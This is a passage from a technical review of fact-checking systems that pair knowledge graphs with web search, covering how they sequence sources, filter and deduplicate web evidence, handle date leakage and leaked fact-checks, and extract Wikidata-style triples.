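This design uses partial evidence that a cascade would discard. Suppose the graph names Meyer Werft as the builder of AIDAstella but lacks the company's location. A cascade would rephrase the whole claim and search the web for it. The agent can search for just the company's location, and the final judge then evaluates the graph triple and the web evidence together.

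The drawback is that the switch now depends on the model judging whether its evidence is sufficient. The model can stop too soon, as in the FEVER errors, or keep retrieving until it reaches the step limit, at which point a special prompt forces a verdict.

An agent that is free to choose its sources may still settle into a regular order. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks triples instead of sentences. The agent has three tools for exploring Wikidata, one for Wikipedia and one for web search. It tended to start with definitions of the entities and relations, then look at links in the graph, and then turn to text. After a web search, it finished 77% of the time.

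The researchers partly taught the agent this order. It consults 200 worked examples that they corrected by hand, and their description of the tools lists web search as a final fallback.

### Tuning the agent's decisions

Gong and colleagues improve the agent's choices by rewriting its prompt, and leave the model's weights unchanged. They do this before the agent sees any test claims:

1. They collect 150 trajectories, or complete records of the agent's actions and results, on claims from FEVER and HoVer. They use 100 for training and 50 for validation.
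2. After each run, the agent criticises its own decisions. It may have stopped too early, expanded the graph for no benefit or mishandled a conflict between sources.
3. Each run earns a reward for a correct verdict and sufficient evidence, with a penalty for unnecessary retrieval.
4. TextGrad, a framework for improving prompts, uses the criticisms to rewrite the prompt. This continues for 20 epochs, or passes through the training trajectories.
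5. They keep the prompt that performs best on the validation trajectories.

TextGrad is named after the gradient, which in ordinary training shows how to change each of a model's weights to reduce its error. TextGrad uses written criticism instead. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this analogy on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. The method often improved the prompts, but training with wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy. A real gradient computed from wrong answers should push a model in the wrong direction.

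They think the most likely explanation is that the method mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step, and seldom learns from particular questions. If that also holds for fact-checking, the tuned prompt may contain sensible habits, such as searching once more before a verdict, but little guidance on which claims to check against which source.

Long tuning runs can also overfit. In *STEVE* (2026), feedback on failed cases improved prompts, but feedback on correctly handled cases sharply reduced accuracy. Many rounds on hard examples alone also made performance worse. Gong and colleagues use criticism of both successes and failures. Their validation set protects against overfitting, but it has only 50 trajectories, so a single changed verdict moves accuracy by two points.

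Tuning added 1.0 to 2.8 points of balanced accuracy on the four benchmarks where it was measured. The training claims all came from Wikipedia-based benchmarks, which could teach the agent to rely too heavily on the graph. Still, some of the benefit carried over to benchmarks not based on Wikipedia, with gains of 1.0 point on LIAR-New and 2.2 on AVeriTeC.

Another option is to train a small separate network to choose the source, as *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does in a system without a knowledge graph. The network takes as input 29 numbers that describe the claim and the search so far, including the claim's category, whether it concerns a recent event, and how much evidence the system has found for and against it. It chooses among eight actions, such as searching the general web, Wikipedia, social media or fact-checking sites, looking for counter-evidence, or stopping. The system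 can make up to five searches per claim.

The network's reward depends mainly on gains in reliability, the system's own estimate of how strongly the evidence supports its current conclusion. The network therefore learns to find evidence that raises this estimate, which helps only if the estimate is justified.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the estimate is always within ε of the ideal value, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most 4*T*ε over *T* searches. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, so the total gain cannot exceed 1. With five searches, the bound reaches 1 when ε is 0.05, so the guarantee is informative only for smaller values of ε.

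### Cost, speed and traceability

The designs differ widely in how often they call a language model. Kolli and colleagues' system makes an estimated one call for every claim, plus two more for the 23% of claims that need new queries and a second verdict.

| System | Coordination | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kolli and colleagues | Graph first, web only after NEI | About 1.5 on average, if a language model judges both stages |
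| Li and colleagues | Graph and Wikipedia text, then merging | At least 5 |
| Ma and colleagues | Agent chooses among graph and text tools | 6.6 to 9.8 on average |
| Gong and colleagues | Graph first, then the agent chooses | Up to 21 for a four-hop graph search and verdict, before any web search |

Ma and colleagues report a cost of $0.006 to $0.011 per triple. The average time was 1.3 to 1.9 seconds with 50 workers running at once, so a single check took roughly 60 to 90 seconds if all the workers were busy. They recommend the system for selective or human-supervised checks.

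Evidence is mixed on whether the extra calls improve results. Ma and colleagues' agent beat a single pass over the same sources with all three models they tried, although it used more computation. Pavlíček and colleagues found no consistent gain from a text-search agent that made 4.3 to 7.2 calls per claim, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 for a single pass.

A cascade's speed depends on what share of claims the graph can settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a graph lookup takes one second and a web search takes five. Parallel retrieval takes five seconds for every claim. A cascade that settles 77% of claims in the graph averages 1 + 0.23 × 5, or about 2.2 seconds, although the claims that need the web take six. If the graph settles only 20% of claims, the cascade averages five seconds, the same as parallel retrieval.

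The cascade's decisions are the easiest to trace because each verdict rests on five triples or five snippets from a known source. Merging makes tracing harder. The summary from Li and colleagues' system need not show which sentences came from Wikidata and which from Wikipedia. GPT-4o may also attribute the evidence it adds to a source it never opened. In the Kentucky example, it cited the department's official website for the headquarters address.

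An agent logs its queries and results, but the log may not show what determined the verdict. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this. They examined 100 correct verdicts and found that the recorded evidence supported 84 of them. For the other 16, the evidence did not show why the verdict was correct.

### Starting with the web for news claims

Searching the web first may work better for news, because the graph often lacks recent events and statements. In Gong and colleagues' tests, web search alone beat the graph alone by 7.1 points on LIAR-New and 9.0 points on AVeriTeC. The gap was similar on FEVER and HoVer, so these results are not evidence that the advantage is specific to news.

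In the error analysis, 83.3% of the agent's wrong verdicts on LIAR-New came after it had requested a web search despite expanding the graph, compared with 29.6% on FEVER. For such claims, the graph search mainly adds delay and cost.

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent prompted to start with web search. For claims about research, it also searches scholarly papers, and it runs code for claims it can check by calculation. A system with a knowledge graph could use a similar rule, sending a claim about a birthplace to the graph first and a claim about yesterday's speech to the web. The system would need to identify the type of claim correctly, and mixed claims would still need both sources.

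If a system searches the web first and stops as soon as it reaches a verdict, it can accept a widely copied rumour without checking the graph. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planted page reporting that Tim Cook has become chief executive of OpenAI. A quick graph lookup could expose the conflict, but after a real change of leadership, the graph might still list the previous chief executive.

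Neither Kolli and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues tested the reverse order, so the case for checking news on the web first rests on the graph's poor coverage, not on a direct comparison.

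## How are web pages searched and filtered before they count as evidence?

A web search can return hundreds of passages, but the judge reads only a few. Kolli et al. and Gong et al. choose those few mainly by how well they match the claim. Neither system checks who published a page, when it appeared or whether it copies another page.

### From a claim to a handful of passages

When the graph stage returns NEI, Kolli and colleagues have GPT-4o mini rewrite the claim as search queries for Google. Each query should have fewer than 12 words and keep the important names, dates and numbers. The cross-encoder that ranked the triples then picks the five most relevant snippets (the short extracts shown under search results) for the judge.

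Keeping the names can skew the search results. For the claim "Barack Obama was born in Kenya", every query would contain "Obama" and "Kenya", so the results would lean towards pages about the rumour. A query such as "Barack Obama place of birth" would find the answer without mentioning Kenya.

Gong and colleagues' system uses each query to look for information missing from the graph, such as the location of AIDAstella's builder in the earlier example. It ranks the resulting documents with BM25, a formula that scores documents higher when they share words with the query, especially rare ones. A language model then assesses each passage for "factual relevance and claim consistency" and attaches a confidence score. The system turns the remaining passages into triples or notes on entries in the graph.

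One of their comparisons suggests that targeting the search query helps a little. An untuned agent that wrote its own queries had higher balanced accuracy than a version with fixed steps, which based its web queries on the claim alone. The gain was 3.7 points on FEVER, 1.3 on HoVer, 0.8 on LIAR-New and 1.6 on AVeriTeC. The agent could also choose its steps, so better queries may explain only part of the gain.

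Both designs can miss evidence that looks nothing like the claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how journalists at PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims. In only 20 cases did the journalists find evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 cases they traced the claim to its origin and showed that the origin was unreliable or did not support it. One claim, that a terrorist in Barcelona was a cousin of Barack Obama, came from a satirical article. Few pages would contain a denial of that claim, so a checker would do better to add a query about where the claim started.

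### Relevance, stance and reliability

A passage is relevant if it addresses the matter in the claim. Its stance is whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Its reliability is how much a reader should trust it. These properties vary independently, as four invented search results for the Kenya claim illustrate.

| Search result | Relevant? | Stance | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
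| Blog post asserting that Obama was born in Kenya | Yes | Supports | No |
| Statement from Hawaii's health department that he was born in Hawaii | Yes | Refutes | Yes |
| Newspaper poll on how many people believe the rumour | Yes | Neither | Yes |
| Travel guide to Kenya | No | Neither | Yes |

A relevance filter removes only the travel guide. A filter that keeps only pages that take a stance on the claim also removes the poll, and a reliability filter removes the blog post. Kolli and colleagues use a cross-encoder that measures relevance, so the blog post could easily reach the judge.

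Under the judge's instructions, a single blog post can decide the verdict. The prompt that Kolli and colleagues publish for the web stage tells GPT-4o mini to return "supported" if at least one snippet clearly confirms the claim, and "refuted" if at least one contradicts it. It does not explain what to do when snippets disagree, and it does not let the model abstain. The researchers' guidelines for people reviewing the system's evidence did tell them to consider whether the sources were reliable.

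Requiring passages to take a stance on the claim can also exclude useful evidence. Glockner and colleagues describe a dataset of passages that Snopes journalists quoted in their fact-checks, and annotators found no stance in 45.5% of them. For a claim about shark deaths from vaccine production, a passage on how manufacturers make a vaccine ingredient may mention neither sharks nor deaths, but the checker may still need it to show that the claim rests on a mistake.

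### Could the consistency filter discard refutations?

Gong and colleagues do not define "claim consistency" or report the filter's prompt, the threshold for dropping a passage, or how later steps use the confidence score. In research on summaries, factual consistency usually means that one text agrees with another. If the filter selects passages that are consistent with the claim in this sense, it will keep the blog post about Kenya and drop the statement from Hawaii. This would do the most harm when checking false claims, which make up 76.0% of the LIAR-New sample and 73.7% of the AVeriTeC sample.

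Other parts of the paper favour a milder reading, for example that the filter checks whether a passage concerns the same people and events as the claim. Gong and colleagues write that they do not treat contradictions between the graph and the web as noise, and they tune the agent to handle them. If the filter removed every refutation, the only contradictions left would be those where a web page supports a claim that the graph refutes.

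The published scores cannot show whether the filter keeps only passages that agree with the claim. With web search alone, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 72.4% on AVeriTeC. A judge that received only supporting passages and believed them would call almost every claim supported and score about 50%. However, the test allowed only two verdicts, so the judge could also have refuted a claim because no supporting passage survived the filter. A system with such a filter could therefore score reasonably well on a benchmark while refuting true claims that the web barely covers.

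Researchers could easily test the filter by running it on passages whose stance people have already labelled and comparing how many supporting and refuting passages it keeps. Developers can also avoid the ambiguity by asking the model whether a passage helps settle the claim in either direction.

### What snippets leave out

A snippet is usually a sentence or two that the search engine picks because it matches the query. An article might open with "A viral post claims that Obama was born in Kenya" and refute the post three paragraphs later. If the snippet contains only the opening, the article appears to support the rumour.

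Kolli and colleagues give an example of a snippet that stops mid-sentence. The claim was "Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president." The evidence was an extract from a 2024 New York Post article, which called Donald Trump the president-elect and broke off after the words "ready for his White". The judge refuted the claim because a president-elect must be eligible for the office. That inference is reasonable, but the snippet doesn't mention a ban.

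Reading full pages brings other problems. *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani, 2025) describes a system that checks chatbot answers against the web. It downloads the first search result, cuts the main text into chunks of 256 characters and gives the model the five chunks closest to the question. In 18 comparisons, each on 100 questions, this evidence raised accuracy 13 times, lowered it three times and made no difference twice.

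The researchers think the losses may come from relying on the first result, which tends to be the most popular page but not necessarily the most informative. Some sites also block automated visitors. The researchers use short chunks, so the model can miss a correction further down a page that the system has downloaded.

Kolli and colleagues did not test full pages, and Ceccarelli and colleagues did not test snippets, so we cannot tell from their results which works better. A sensible compromise is to use snippets to choose pages, then extract longer passages from those pages along with the surrounding sentences.

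### Checking who published a page

Historians and journalists routinely ask who produced a document and why. *Attacks by Content* (2025) calls this source criticism and notes that automated fact-checking has traditionally left it out. Gong and colleagues leave credibility assessment to future work.

Some newer systems filter web pages using ratings of news outlets. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes an agent that looks up each site in Media Bias/Fact Check, a service in which people rate publishers. The agent drops sites rated poorly for factual reporting or political bias. It then extracts passages from the remaining pages and stores each with its web address, rating and time of extraction, so that readers can trace it.

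Ratings of whole outlets are a crude way to filter pages. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models look for information, used the same rating service and notes that the service covers only Western sources. A filter that drops unrated sites would therefore discard much of the world's press, along with many small local outlets. Ratings also apply to publishers rather than individual articles, and a good newspaper may quote a rumour without endorsing it.

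Another option is to let the judge weigh the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models weigh sources without special instructions. Each model saw two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organisation, each attributed to an invented source. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

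That ranking is a sensible default, but it doesn't suit every claim. Schuster and colleagues recall a 1951 study in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. An eyewitness can likewise know more than a ministry. *Attacks by Content* therefore points to a system that searches for evidence about the source and passes it to the model, which can then consider the source's expertise on the subject.

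Checking that a verdict matches its citations cannot replace filtering the pages themselves. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes answers that faithfully reflect the cited page even though the page is unreliable or contains disinformation. Such answers would pass a check that the evidence supports the justification.

### Copies and planted pages

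Five web pages that agree may all repeat one report, because news agencies sell the same story to many newspapers and outlets often reprint press releases. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of how duplicated news misleads model judges, notes that the two-source rule in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications.

The ranking step can make this worse because a cross-encoder scores each snippet separately. Five copies of an agency story will receive similar scores and could take all five places in the packet, making one source look like five to the judge.

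Schuster and colleagues found that repeated text moved models much more than an additional source did. They gave models conflicting information from a government agency and from social media users, the sources that models trusted most and least. When two tables from different users gave the same information, the models switched to the users' version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. The shift was 30 points when both tables came from the same user, but only 6 points when a single table named both users as its sources.

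Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but it usually did not restore their original preference. Fine-tuning a small model and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect by up to 79.2%. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so models that reason before answering may be less vulnerable.

Deleting near-identical text catches straight copies but misses paraphrases. Grouping all reports of an event catches both, but it also merges them with independent confirmations. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a better test, tracing each page to its "evidence root", where its information first came from. Ten newspapers that reprint one agency report share a root. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to the same event have separate roots, and each can expose the other's mistakes. Provenance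 records make this tracing possible only if they go back further than the page's address.

Some publishers deliberately repeat a falsehood, and language models make it easy to produce many pages meant to sway AI search tools. Pages written around a claim will easily pass a relevance filter. New sites may have no credibility rating, and several of them can look like independent sources that agree. Schuster and colleagues link the effect of repetition to findings that chatbots pass on disinformation, and cite earlier work in which models favoured text written by other models.

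None of these studies measured how often planted pages reach a fact-checker's evidence packet. The knowledge graph offers some protection for the facts it covers, since a planted page cannot change, for example, a triple about Obama's birthplace. For a claim about yesterday's events, the checker has little to judge by beyond the source, the evidence root and whether independent reports exist.

### Pages from after the claim

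Researchers usually test fact-checkers on old claims, and the web now contains information about those claims that nobody had at the time. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much this later information helps. They recovered publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC from web addresses and page metadata. Of the 2,232 answers with a trustworthy date, 18.8% came from pages published after the claim, although AVeriTeC's annotators were meant to use only earlier documents.

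Lu and Setiawan then asked Qwen3-14B, an open model, to judge 2,513 claims. It was 78.2% accurate with only the evidence they could date to before each claim, and 84.4% accurate with all the evidence, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding. But they had found no earlier evidence for 54% of the claims, so the model had nothing to read for those claims in the first test. On the remaining claims, the gain was 3.1 points. They treat this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because their date rule also discarded pages that they could not date.

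The effect of later evidence depends on the collection. On QuanTemp++, a benchmark of claims about quantities, it made almost no difference (0.05 points) because the collection contains little such evidence.

Search engines' date filters can let through pages with information from after the cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, fetching roughly 100 pages for each. With Google's filter set to the day each question opened, 71% of the questions still had at least one page with major information from after that day, and 41% had a page that gave away the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model judged the pages, and it gave the same score as human reviewers for 76% of a sample of 134.

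They found four main ways for later information to get in:

- A page keeps its original date while its owner updates it. A missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- A box of related articles shows recent headlines beside an old story.
- The stated date is wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
- A complete list omits an event. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 with no war in it shows that no war had happened by 2024.

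Checking the date on each page would not fix these problems. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of the web frozen before the cutoff, but they did not test this.

Even with a frozen copy, the model can still use what it learned in training. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B claims without any evidence, then replaced the names with placeholders. The share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most claims were false and the model tended to answer "false". An older model, whose training data predated almost all the claims, showed no such drop.

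Outside a test, evidence published after the claim is often useful, because someone who asks today about a claim from 2020 usually wants the best current answer. The checker still needs to match the evidence to the time the claim refers to, because facts change. Glockner and colleagues examined 40 false claims for which a search had found supporting evidence. Five of the claims had become true after they were made, and the pages supporting the other 35 were misinformation.

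### When the search finds the finished fact-check

The most serious kind of later evidence is the fact-check from which the benchmark took its label. Glockner and colleagues call this leaked evidence, and they argue that a realistic test needs evidence that is sufficient to settle the claim but not leaked. Of the 16 datasets they surveyed, ten used real misinformation, and none of those ten met both conditions.

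MultiFC is a large dataset of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, with evidence gathered through Google searches. An automatic search of its 16,244 false or misleading claims found that 69.7% had at least one snippet that came from a fact-checking site or contained a phrase suggesting that it had leaked from a fact-check. A manual check confirmed leaks in 97 of 100 flagged claims and found them in 32 of 100 claims that the search had not flagged. If both samples are representative, about 77% of the false or misleading claims have leaked evidence.

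A classifier can exploit such leaks without checking the claim. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict the verdict from the snippets alone, without the claim. It was right on 59% of PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence and 23% of the rest. Part of the gap could come from differences between the two groups of claims, but the model also did worse when the researchers replaced leaked evidence with unleaked evidence for the same claims.

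Current search tools often find the published fact-checks of the claims being tested. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked models to rate 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. GPT-4o with web search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, and a smaller version did so in 44%. Among answers that included any link, the shares were about 72% and 70%. Search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50, but scores on these claims partly measure how well the model looks up PolitiFact's rating.

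When DeVerna and colleagues also gave GPT-4o summaries of PolitiFact articles, each with its verdict attached, the model's macro-F1 reached 0.90. This is good evidence that the model could be useful for matching new posts to claims that journalists have already checked, since false claims often return. It is weak evidence of how the model would handle a claim that nobody has investigated.

Blocking fact-checking sites makes the test more realistic but much harder. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known American fact-checking sites, along with snippets that contained words such as "fact-check" or "debunk". This left 667 claims with no evidence. Such a filter can also remove useful pages that merely mention a debunking, and it misses leaked verdicts that use different words. For example, one leaked snippet in MultiFC, from Pinterest, included the words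 "Fake news reports that".

Neither Kolli and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues report blocking fact-checking sites or limiting the dates of web pages. This matters most for the LIAR-New results, because PolitiFact has published an article about every claim in that benchmark. Other systems that searched the live web in the same tests could find those articles too, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual scores.

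## What is gained and lost when web text is turned into triples?

After filtering, a system can give the judge the web passages as text, as Kolli and colleagues do, or convert them into triples first, as Gong and colleagues do. With triples, the judge receives one connected set of facts and can follow a link from the graph to a link from the web. But it reads another model's version of the passages instead of the original wording.

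### From a sentence to a triple

Gong and colleagues describe their conversion only briefly. Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Wikontic*, set out a similar process in more detail. Their system builds a graph in Wikidata's format from any text:

1. A language model writes candidate triples and notes the type of each entity, along with details such as dates. From a sentence about Christopher Nolan directing the film *Inception* in 2010, it extracts (Nolan, directed, Inception), the types human and film, and the qualifier "point in time: 2010".
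2. A search finds the ten closest entity types in Wikidata for each name, and the model picks one.
3. The system lists the relations that Wikidata allows between the two types, in either direction, and ranks them by similarity to the model's wording. The model picks one. This can turn "directed", which runs from Nolan to the film, into "director", which runs from the film to Nolan.
4. A search finds up to ten similar names already in the graph, and the model decides whether any of them refers to the same thing. If so, "Nolan" becomes "Christopher Nolan".

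Steps 2 and 3 are schema alignment, which fits a triple to the graph's types and relations. Without schema alignment and name matching, "NYC located in USA" and "New York City in-country United States" would look like two separate facts.

Alignment catches some nonsensical triples, such as one in which a film directs a person, but it can't catch a false triple whose types are correct, such as one that names Nolan as the director of *Titanic*. When a statement has no close counterpart in Wikidata, such as "the minister denied approving the contract", the model may choose a relation that distorts it.

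When Gong and colleagues merge the results with the graph, they skip triples the graph already has. If a passage explains something about an existing entity, they attach the text to that entity as an annotation. The graph's facts remain more trusted, but this does not settle which source to follow when the two conflict.

Skipping existing triples prevents repetition from swaying the verdict, because the judge receives a birthplace only once even if ten newspapers reprint it. But it removes independent confirmations as well. It could also discard new information. For example, if Wikidata lists someone as a company's chief executive and an article reports that she held the post until last month, a system that compares only the subject, relation and object will skip the article's triple and lose the end date.

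### What a bare triple leaves out

In an invented example, a news site reports, "According to a former colleague, Maria Lund probably joined the board of Tarnholt Shipping in March 2019." A model that extracts a bare triple and aligns it with Wikidata would produce (Tarnholt Shipping, board member, Maria Lund). The company comes first because Wikidata lists board members on the organisation's entry. The triple leaves out the source, the doubt and the date, so the claim reads as plain fact with no time limit.

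| Part of the sentence | Where Wikidata could record it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| "in March 2019" | A "start time" qualifier | The judge supports a claim that Lund was on the board in 2015 |
| "probably" | A qualifier such as "sourcing circumstances", with the value "hypothesis" | The judge treats a guess as an established fact |
| "According to a former colleague" | Partly in the reference, which identifies the article | The judge cannot consider how the speaker would know |

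Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, write qualifiers in square brackets after the triple. In their notation, the fuller version would be:

(Tarnholt Shipping, board member, Maria Lund) [start time: March 2019, sourcing circumstances: hypothesis]

Even this version requires a judgement about what "probably" refers to. If the colleague was sure that Lund had joined and unsure only of the month, the qualifier "hypothesis" would be misleading. Wikidata has other qualifiers for uncertain dates, such as "latest start date". It gives Plato's date of birth an earliest date of 428 BCE and a latest date of 427 BCE.

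Attribution is harder to keep. Wikidata records the source of a statement in a separate reference, and a qualifier called "statement supported by" can also name a source, but it can't point to an unnamed colleague, who has no entry. Losing the attribution matters most when the claim is about who said something. For claims with wording such as "said" or "according to", Pavlíček and colleagues use a second model call to check whether the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time. That check can't be done on a bare triple, because it includes no passage to examine.

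Some qualifiers matter more than others. Falquet and Aljalbout classified the 300 most important ones in a copy of Wikidata from January 2025 into four groups:

- Context qualifiers limit when, where or to which part of something a statement applies.
- Epistemic qualifiers express uncertainty or dispute.
- Structural qualifiers complete a value, as when a boiling point needs a pressure.
- Additional qualifiers supply extra detail, such as the fact that Jimmy Carter was the 39th US president.

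Only the additional group can be removed without changing what the statement means, so a system that converts text into triples should treat the other groups as part of the fact.

About 20% of Wikidata's 1.6 billion statements have a qualifier, such as a date, so most are undated. A missing date can mean different things. The Eiffel Tower's three floors have no date because the number applies throughout its existence. The Aletsch Glacier's thickness of 900 metres has no date either, but the figure may be true only now. If a triple extracted from a news article has no date, the model may also have dropped it.

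Missing dates do more harm when a checker combines facts. Falquet and Aljalbout show how to correct an inference rule so that it joins two statements only if their periods of validity, T₁ and T₂, overlap:

(s₁, p₁, v₁)[T₁] and (s₂, p₂, v₂)[T₂] → (s₃, p₃, v₃)[T₁ ∩ T₂], provided that T₁ ∩ T₂ is not empty

Suppose Tarnholt belonged to a larger group until 2016. Lund joined in 2019, so her job at Tarnholt doesn't show that she worked for the group. Without the dates, the two triples link Lund to the group, and the judge may support a false claim that she worked for it.

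Some extraction methods remove wording deliberately. *SocraticKG* (2026) describes instructions to reduce each relation to a concise verb phrase and skip relations that remain ambiguous. Short relations are easier to match, but shortening could turn "is expected to join" into "joins". *Data Overdose?* (2025) instead describes adding a fourth field to each triple for context. That field could hold the colleague, the doubt and the date in ordinary words, but queries could not filter on them as easily as on Wikidata's qualifiers.

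### How accurate are extracted triples?

Nguyen and colleagues measured the quality of the graph behind DeLIVeR, their question-planning system, by manually checking a random sample of 500 triples that GPT-4 had extracted from text.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entity precision | 94.2% | The subjects and objects match the source text |
| Triple fidelity | 91.8% | The whole triple is correct as a unit |
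| Relation recall | 88.5% | The graph includes the key relations in the text |
| Noise | 3.4% | The triple has no basis in the text |

These figures are good for single triples, but errors add up when a verdict needs several. If errors are independent, three triples will all be faithful about 77% of the time (0.918³). Errors probably cluster, though, since a model that misreads who "she" is will get every triple about her wrong. Clustering would raise the figure to at most 92%. It cannot fall below about 75%.

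The same calculation with recall gives a 69% chance that the graph includes all three relations a claim needs. A missing triple is usually less dangerous than a wrong one, because the system can still search further or return NEI. The recall figure is also less certain, because a sample of extracted triples does not include the relations GPT-4 missed, and Nguyen and colleagues do not explain how they counted them.

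Their graph came from the evidence supplied with three fact-checking datasets, LIAR, FEVER and PolitiFact, not from Wikidata. The triples therefore did not have to fit Wikidata's types and relations, and the figures exclude any errors this step would add. Web pages with advertisements, quotations and half-finished updates may also be harder to convert than curated evidence.

They delete entities that connect to fewer than two others, which cuts noise but can also erase the only report about an obscure person. They also add timestamps to the 58.7% of links for which the text provides them, and favour links dated closest to the claim's publication. That suits a claim about who holds an office now, but it could mislead the judge about a claim published this year that concerns events in 2010.

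With its larger model, DeLIVeR scored 9 to 11 F1 points higher than HippoRAG2, the closest rival, on the three datasets. HippoRAG2 also retrieves through a graph, so the comparison is better evidence about how DeLIVeR asks questions than about triples versus text.

Chepurova and colleagues measured how much information from 100 articles remained after conversion to triples. Using a language model as the judge, they scored their own system at up to 86% and GraphRAG, a widely used graph-building method, at 48%. The test does not count false triples, so a method that added many of them could still score well.

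Models sometimes add triples from memory. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) gives the example of a model that infers the researchers' simulation method from the name of a piece of software. The inference may be correct, but the text does not contain it. In a fact-checker, such a triple would enter the evidence as if it came from the web page. *EMERGE* (2025) describes a possible safeguard. A model is given the text and the triples and flags any triple it cannot infer from the text, with a prompt that allows common sense but not outside knowledge.

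Errors can also arise when a system turns triples back into sentences for the judge. *OMNIA* (2026) reports that, in a test on 500 triples, a simple prompt changed the meaning of 8%. Explicitly telling the model to keep each triple as it was, valid or not, reduced this to zero. Without that instruction, a model may correct a false triple, hiding the source's error from the judge.

### Filling gaps in an incomplete graph

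The best evidence that extracted triples can help comes from checkers that cannot process text. Path-based checkers, like the early one by Ciampaglia and colleagues, fail when the graph lacks the connections they need. For example, Wikidata's entry for Edith Frank lacked links to her husband, Otto, and her daughter Anne. *No Need to Be a Know-It-All* (Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) presents SHALLKNOW, a system for filling such gaps from Wikipedia.

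SHALLKNOW collects the Wikipedia articles about the entities in the statements, and the articles they link to. A language model rewrites each article as a plain paragraph, and another tool replaces pronouns with names. Two specialised extraction models then produce triples that use Wikidata's relations. If they find fewer than two triples for every three sentences, a language model looks for more and may create new relations.

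For 3,238 entities, the process yielded 160,452 triples in about 85 hours. Qudus and colleagues then filtered the language model's triples, removing 23,339 that duplicated facts in Wikidata and 4,480 that broke its type rules. Two experts checked 100 of the remaining triples with existing relations and 100 with new ones, and judged 86% and 89% accurate, respectively. These samples are too small to show that the two groups differ in accuracy. At 86% accuracy, three independent triples would all be correct about 64% of the time.

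They tested ten path-based checkers on three sets of statements, with and without the extra triples. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a checker gives a true statement a higher score than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows four of the checkers.

| Checker | BPDP 22 (206 statements) | FactBench Mix 22 (1,129) | FAVEL-DS (327) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPAAL | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.51 → 0.75 |
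| FAVEL, which combines several checkers | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| PredPath | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| Adamic Adar | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.55 → 0.67 |

Scores rose in 28 of the 30 combinations of checker and dataset and stayed the same in the other two, although some gains were tiny. COPAAL gained the most, rising from near chance to 0.75 on FAVEL-DS. Gains were smallest on BPDP 22, and Qudus and colleagues attribute this to its statements already being well connected in the graph.

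The extra triples mostly raised the scores of true statements and did little to help identify false ones. Qudus and colleagues expected this, because graphs and articles usually record what is true and rarely include evidence that a claim is false. A checker that mostly receives false claims would therefore benefit less from them.

These results show that a checker that relies on paths through the graph does better with imperfect triples than with missing ones. They do not show that triples are better than text for a language model, which could read the Wikipedia article directly. The test statements were already triples with known entities, so they had no hedges or quotations to lose in conversion.

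### Should the judge read triples or the source text?

Triples are most useful when a claim refers to people or things indirectly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking*, convert both the claim and the evidence into triples and use placeholders for anything the claim does not name. One of their claims is that the man who produced the album *Arabia Mountain* co-wrote a song sung by Lily Allen. It becomes three triples:

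- (x₁, was sung by, Lily Allen)
- (x₂, produced, Arabia Mountain)
- (x₂, co-wrote, x₁)

The system first solves the triples with one unknown, finding that x₁ is "Littlest Things" and x₂ is Mark Ronson. It then checks whether Ronson co-wrote "Littlest Things" and labels the claim as supported. A simpler method wrongly refutes the claim after splitting it into separate sentences, one of which is about an unidentified "man".

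On HoVer claims that need four articles, this method reached a macro-F1 of 67.5% when the system had to retrieve the evidence itself, compared with 59.2% for the best rival. On claims that need two articles, the advantage was only about four points. All the work used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a newer model may be able to follow such links in ordinary text without help.

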